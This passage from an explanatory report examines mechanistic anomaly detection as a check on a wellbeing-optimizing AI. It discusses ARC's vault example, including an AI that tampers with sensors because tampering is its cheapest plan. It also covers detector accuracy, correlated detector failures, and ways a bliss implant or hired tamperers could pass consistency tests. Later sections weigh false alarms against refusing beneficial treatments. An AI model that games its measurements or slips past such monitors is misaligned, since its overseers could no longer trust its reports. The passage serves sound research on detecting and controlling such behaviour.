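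Sometimes the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, so Alice and Bob agree. This is the closest parallel to bliss, because the output is the same and only the reason differs. Detectors did about as well on these questions as on the others. The best one for Llama scored 0.76 when the answers agreed and 0.77 when they didn't. This is encouraging evidence that detectors can pick up the reason for an output even when the output looks normal. But they may have responded to the model recognizing a Bob-like name and not to the faulty rule.

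A detector that averages 0.85 still misses many anomalies. If suspicion scores for normal and anomalous cases followed Gaussian distributions with the same spread, it would catch about 43% of anomalies when set to give false alarms on 5% of normal cases. A detector at 0.76 would catch about 26%. Those rates might be useful for filtering training data, where developers get many chances to find a problem, but they would be poor protection against a permanent change to someone's brain.

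Using several of these detectors together may not help much. The performance of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and network layers, so they tended to fail in the same places. Detectors that estimated which parts of the network mattered were less similar to them and sometimes beat chance where the activation-based ones didn't. But simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve the results.

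Earlier experiments dealt with false measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provided datasets for testing methods of detecting them. According to Johnston and colleagues, the researchers generated stories with questions about them, and paired the true answers with measurements that could be wrong. Simple techniques beat the baselines but left considerable room for improvement. These results are less relevant to bliss, where the measurements would be right.

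Nobody appears to have tested such a detector on causes of happiness, but the experiment would be fairly easy. ARC suggests testing whether a detector can tell if a language model predicts that a story character will scream because the character is frightened or because the character is excited. Researchers could do the same with cheerful characters. The trusted stories would give ordinary reasons, such as good news or time with friends, and the test stories would include drugs and implants. Some test stories should describe ordinary happiness in unusual settings, such as the Antarctic station, to check that the detector isn't just reacting to unfamiliar words.

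### Where the research stands in 2026

Jenner notes that there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and considers finding one arguably the biggest part of the problem. An ARC researcher likewise writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The overview lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner" while ARC works on explaining why models perform well.

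That work could still lead back to caution based on how the reward comes about. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes a plan to find explanations of how neural networks behave, use them to predict what the networks will do in new situations, and use those predictions to train better-behaved models. He believes explanations would also let developers define a model's training goal in terms of the causes of what it observes. For wellbeing, such a goal might reward happiness that comes from someone's life but not happiness from a device. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on such goals recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle.

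The plan assumes that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. It also assumes that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems far more capable than people make its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

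## Telling harmful new routes from beneficial ones

Even a perfect detector of new causes of happiness could not tell harmful ones from beneficial ones, because good inventions are new causes too. The first patients to recover because of a new cancer drug become happier by a route absent from the training examples. A system that treats every new route with caution could therefore hold back the drug along with engineered bliss.

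### The cancer cure

Vaniver raised this objection in a comment on ARC's 2022 proposal for mechanistic anomaly detection. In the vault example, the AI only has to keep things as they are. Vaniver thought important tasks typically involve doing something new, such as finding a safe cure for a cancer that has none. Nobody can check that such a cure works for the normal reason, because there are no earlier cures to compare it with.

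Christiano replied that only the appearance of health needs a normal cause. The patient should look healthy on camera because they are healthy, not because someone altered the footage, but whatever made them healthy can be new.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, who developed the proposal with Christiano, said the diamond in the vault stands for a human who is happy, healthy and alive. Xu wants people to look that way for the normal reason, but he accepts any reason for their actually being that way, so an AI could still protect them from a meteor with a new kind of shield.

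Taken literally, this formula permits engineered bliss. People with a bliss implant look happy for the normal reason, which is that they are happy, and the implant counts as "any reason" for being happy. The requirement that people be healthy and alive rules out an implant that makes them starve, but not one that leaves them healthy.

### How a check can ignore the cause of a good outcome

ARC describes the same difficulty in its vault example. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because a thief tampers with the sensors. If the training examples contain no attempted thefts, the defence is as new as the tampering, so a simple check for novelty would flag both.

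The remedy described earlier is to trace two sensors' readings back to a common cause, and Xu explains why this could work. Suppose a camera and a scale each report a diamond half the time. If their readings were unrelated, both would report one 25% of the time, but in training both do so 50% of the time because a real diamond triggers both. Simultaneous errors might be so rare that an explanation can omit them and still account for 99.9% of what happened in training. That explanation fails if somebody makes both sensors err together, but it still holds if the diamond is defended in a new way.

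He gives an example with five levers that cost $1 each. Flipping the first three builds a wall that stops the thief, while the fourth and fifth each make one sensor report a diamond. Tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so an AI looking for the cheapest plan would tamper. With the check in place, it has to build the wall.

A wellbeing version, invented for this report, has six levers that cost $1 each. The first three find a lonely person friends, a job and a better home. The fourth falsifies their satisfaction survey, the fifth edits a smile into their video calls, and the sixth switches on a bliss implant. The check rules out using the fourth and fifth together but allows the sixth, because the person's survey answers and smile then reflect a real mood. The implant is also the cheapest plan available, since it uses only one lever.

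### Three places to put the check

To stop this, designers have to check an earlier link, between people's circumstances and their mood. In the previous comparison with a better job, familiar circumstances explained only 8% of the implant's effect. The table adds two medical treatments, again with invented figures. The cancer cure helps mainly by restoring health and activity, and the antidepressant helps partly by getting someone to see friends and work again.

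| | Cancer cure | Antidepressant | Engineered bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in wellbeing | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Gain through familiar circumstances | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Familiar share | 88% | 60% | 8% |
| Unexplained gain | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |

If the AI must ask a human whenever the familiar share is below 50%, it will ask only about bliss. A limit of 1 unexplained point gives the same result.

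The result changes if designers move the check back again, to the treatment itself. Nobody in the trusted examples has taken the new cancer drug, so all 2.5 points now come from an unfamiliar source, and the cure's familiar share falls from 88% to zero. The AI then flags the cure along with the implant. It would also flag a new antidepressant, yet accept one with identical effects that many people in the data already take.

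| What the check asks | New cancer cure | New antidepressant | Engineered bliss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person look happy because they feel happy? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Do they feel happy because of familiar circumstances? | Passes | Passes | Alarm |
| Did familiar means produce those circumstances? | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

Only the middle question separates bliss from the two treatments, but designers can't learn from the training data that they should ask it. They would choose it because they think happiness should come from how a person's life is going. A hedonist would be content with the top question, at least as a test of whether the outcome is good. Someone who distrusts all new medical technology might insist on the bottom one. Deciding which path has to be familiar is a value judgement, even though how much of a gain comes through each path is a factual matter.

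### Cases that the middle question handles badly

Even the antidepressant's 60% depends on how designers count. The person may have started seeing friends again because the drug had already lifted their mood a little. If designers traced that activity back to the drug, the familiar share would be zero. One reason not to is that the friendships are real and the person's mood now depends on them.

A drug that amplified pleasure would be harder to classify. It might leave someone's friends, work and hobbies unchanged but make each far more enjoyable. All the extra happiness would come through familiar activities, so a check of the path alone would pass the drug. Checking what had changed would show that only the person's response to those activities was new. But a good treatment for anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, would also change only that response. The two differ in whether the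 drug restores an ordinary response or goes far beyond it.

Pain relief for a dying patient causes the opposite problem. It may not improve what they can do or their future, so almost none of its benefit would come through improved circumstances. The system could learn to treat pain relief as familiar if the trusted examples included palliative care. Otherwise it would flag an uncontroversial treatment.

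### How often good plans would cause an alarm

A 2025 critique by a former ARC researcher extends the vault example. A thief sends a swarm of nanobots, which appear nowhere in the training examples, to carry off the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. The researcher doubted that anyone could define "the usual reason" so that this defence counts as usual and sensor tampering does not.

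According to the critique, others at ARC accept that a check based only on examples would produce some false alarms, but expect them in more outlandish situations. The researcher feared that even a thief using a slightly different drill might cause one. Nobody can settle this yet, because no working version of the method exists.

A drug that differs from an approved one by a few atoms is the medical equivalent of the unfamiliar drill. A check on the drug's chemistry might flag every such variant, but a check on how circumstances affect mood would be less sensitive to the change, as long as both drugs helped people in the same way.

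Some evidence suggests that detectors of unusual mechanisms respond to novelty in general. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* reports preliminary results in which its method, tested mainly on hidden triggers, also detected images from outside the training distribution. This is useful for catching unanticipated faults, but a wellbeing AI using such a detector could also flag a beneficial treatment merely because it is new.

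False alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Suppose an AI considers 10,000 new plans a year, 100 of them harmful. A detector that catches 95% of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 20% of the others will raise 2,075 alarms. Only 95 of those, fewer than one in twenty, will be for harmful plans. Reviewers who have approved the last thirty flagged plans may not look closely at the next one.

### Looking for contradictions in a half-finished plan

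A different test tries to avoid this problem by looking for a feature found only in tampering. As ARC points out, false sensor readings agree only because somebody designed them to. If the tampering stopped halfway, one camera might show the diamond while another showed an empty vault.

The proposed test removes some of the AI's actions from a plan and predicts what the sensors would then show. An honest defence with half its steps missing might fail, but if it did, both cameras would show the theft. If some partial version of the plan produces contradictory readings, the AI was probably tampering. The nanobot defence could pass because the test doesn't depend on whether the AI's methods are familiar.

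The former ARC researcher liked the idea but saw several difficulties:

- A plan with 30 separate actions has more than a billion partial versions, so the AI would need an efficient way to search them.
- An AI could hire people to do the tampering. Removing half of the hiring process might mean that nobody does the job, in which case the readings would agree.
- If a thief also tried to tamper with the cameras, an honest AI would have to defend all of them. Removing half of its defence would leave some cameras showing false pictures, so the test would flag the honest plan.

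ARC hopes to deal with hired tamperers by removing parts of the explanation for why a plan works, rather than removing physical actions. The researcher never understood how this would work in practice. For instance, the explanation for an honest defence presumably includes the fact that gravity is constant, and it is unclear what the cameras should show once that fact is removed.

Engineered bliss could pass the test even without these difficulties. With the surgery half finished, the implant would do nothing, so the person's survey answers and expression would both be ordinary. Running the implant at half strength would make both moderately cheerful. The readings would agree at every stage because they all come from a real feeling. The German patient's two ratings likewise improved together at each step up to 4 volts.

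A modified test might do better. It would remove the things that normally make the person happy, rather than parts of the plan, and predict the person's mood without them. Suppose everyone in the invented comparison starts at 5 out of 10. The cancer cure raises wellbeing to 7.5, and removing the restored health and activity lowers it to 5.3. The antidepressant raises it to 6, and removing the friends and work lowers it to 5.4. Bliss raises it to 7.5, and removing the usual sources of happiness lowers it only to 7.3. The contradiction to look for would be a mood that stays high after the person loses almost everything that normally supports it.

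This test relies on the same value judgement as the middle question, that a mood is faulty if it doesn't respond to events. It also needs an AI that can predict how people react to losses, and those reactions vary. Some people recover quickly from a bereavement without any implant.

### Refusing, asking or running a trial

The AI's response to an alarm should depend on how much would be lost by waiting and how hard a mistake would be to undo. It could refuse to carry out the plan, ask people to investigate, or run a reversible trial.

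To compare these options, suppose someone with 40 years to live is considering a permanent bliss implant. The implant has a 90% chance of improving their life by 2.5 points a year and a 10% chance of making it worse by the same amount. Either a year of investigation or a year's trial would reveal whether it would help or harm them.

| Response | Expected gain over 40 years |
|---|---|
| Install the implant permanently at once | 80 |
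| Refuse | 0 |
| Investigate for a year, then proceed only if it is good | 87.75 |
| Run a reversible one-year trial, then continue only if it is good | 89.75 |

Refusing is by far the worst option under these assumptions. Investigating first gives up a year of probable benefit but avoids the risk of 40 bad years, so it is better than installing the implant immediately unless the chance that the implant is good exceeds about 97.6%. The trial is best because the person can benefit during the first year too, and a bad implant would harm them for only that year.

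But for bliss, the assumption about the trial is probably wrong. The participant would feel wonderful whether a hedonist or a critic is right about what makes a life go well, so a trial that relied on mood would always end in a decision to continue. Its expected gain would fall to 80, the same as installing the implant with no check. A useful trial would have to measure other things, such as whether participants still cared for their children and how they reacted to bad news.

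Participants should also agree on an end date before the trial starts. *Reward Function Design* notes that many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drugs would feel rewarding. Some people with an opioid addiction take naltrexone, which in effect changes their reward system to match what they want for themselves. The post also notes that when an AI system learns from the results of its actions, correction comes too late for some plans, such as editing its own reward function. A bliss implant makes a comparable change to a person, which is another reason to get their agreement beforehand.

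A year of research could reveal that an implant causes neglect or wears out, but it could not establish whether hedonism is true, so the table overstates what asking can achieve. Asking would still give the person a chance to decline, a benefit the figures don't include.

A cancer cure calls for a different response, because a year's investigation would come too late for a patient with six months to live. A trial is more attractive, partly because doctors can measure a tumour without relying on how the patient feels. In an emergency such as an approaching meteor, there might be no time for an investigation or a trial, so people would need to have decided in advance what the AI may do without asking.

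Xu describes a simple routine for less urgent cases. The system approves every mechanism that occurred in training and flags everything else. People then inspect what it flags and add anything harmless to the approved list. He thinks this could work if the world isn't changing too fast and the AI doesn't need to do things that humans can't understand.

For bliss, a lot would depend on how broadly people worded each approval. Suppose they allowed an implant for one patient with severe depression whom no other treatment had helped. If they added "mood implants" to the list, the AI could offer them to everybody without setting off another alarm. A narrower entry would specify the patient's condition, the strength of the stimulation and a deadline for review.

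Detectors will also miss some harmful plans, as they missed some faulty answers in the tests by Johnston and colleagues. Designers could therefore require the AI to ask before permanently altering someone's brain, even if no detector has flagged the plan.

### The hedonist's objection

A hedonist can object that any ban on new routes to happiness would prolong avoidable suffering, since every familiar route was once new. Ether, which surgeons began using as an anaesthetic in the 1840s, acts directly on the brain and does nothing to improve the patient's circumstances. An AI trained on earlier operations would have found no precedent for a patient who lay calmly through an amputation. If it had refused to allow ether for that reason, patients would have continued to suffer the pain of surgery.

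The objection is especially serious for people who haven't found happiness through ordinary routes. Someone with severe depression may have friends, money and interesting work and still feel terrible. A system that requires happiness to come through familiar circumstances would reject the direct treatment this person needs, while readily approving a better job for someone already content.

Designers could treat relief differently from enhancement. They might accept direct effects on mood that bring a person no higher than the ordinary range. The German patient's neurologist applied a similar limit when he stopped at a setting that felt roughly normal. A hedonist would ask why good feelings above the ordinary range should not be worth having. Defenders of the limit need a reason beyond its familiarity, such as the importance of being able to respond to events.

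The objection is much weaker against asking than against refusing. In the 40-year example, a year's investigation loses 2.25 points of expected benefit, while a permanent refusal loses 90. But asking amounts to refusing if the people who answer always say no, and surveys suggest that many would reject a world of constant bliss. Some might object because the procedure is strange rather than harmful. One way to limit that bias is to let people with severe, lasting suffering decide for themselves, after independent advice, whether to try a reversible treatment.
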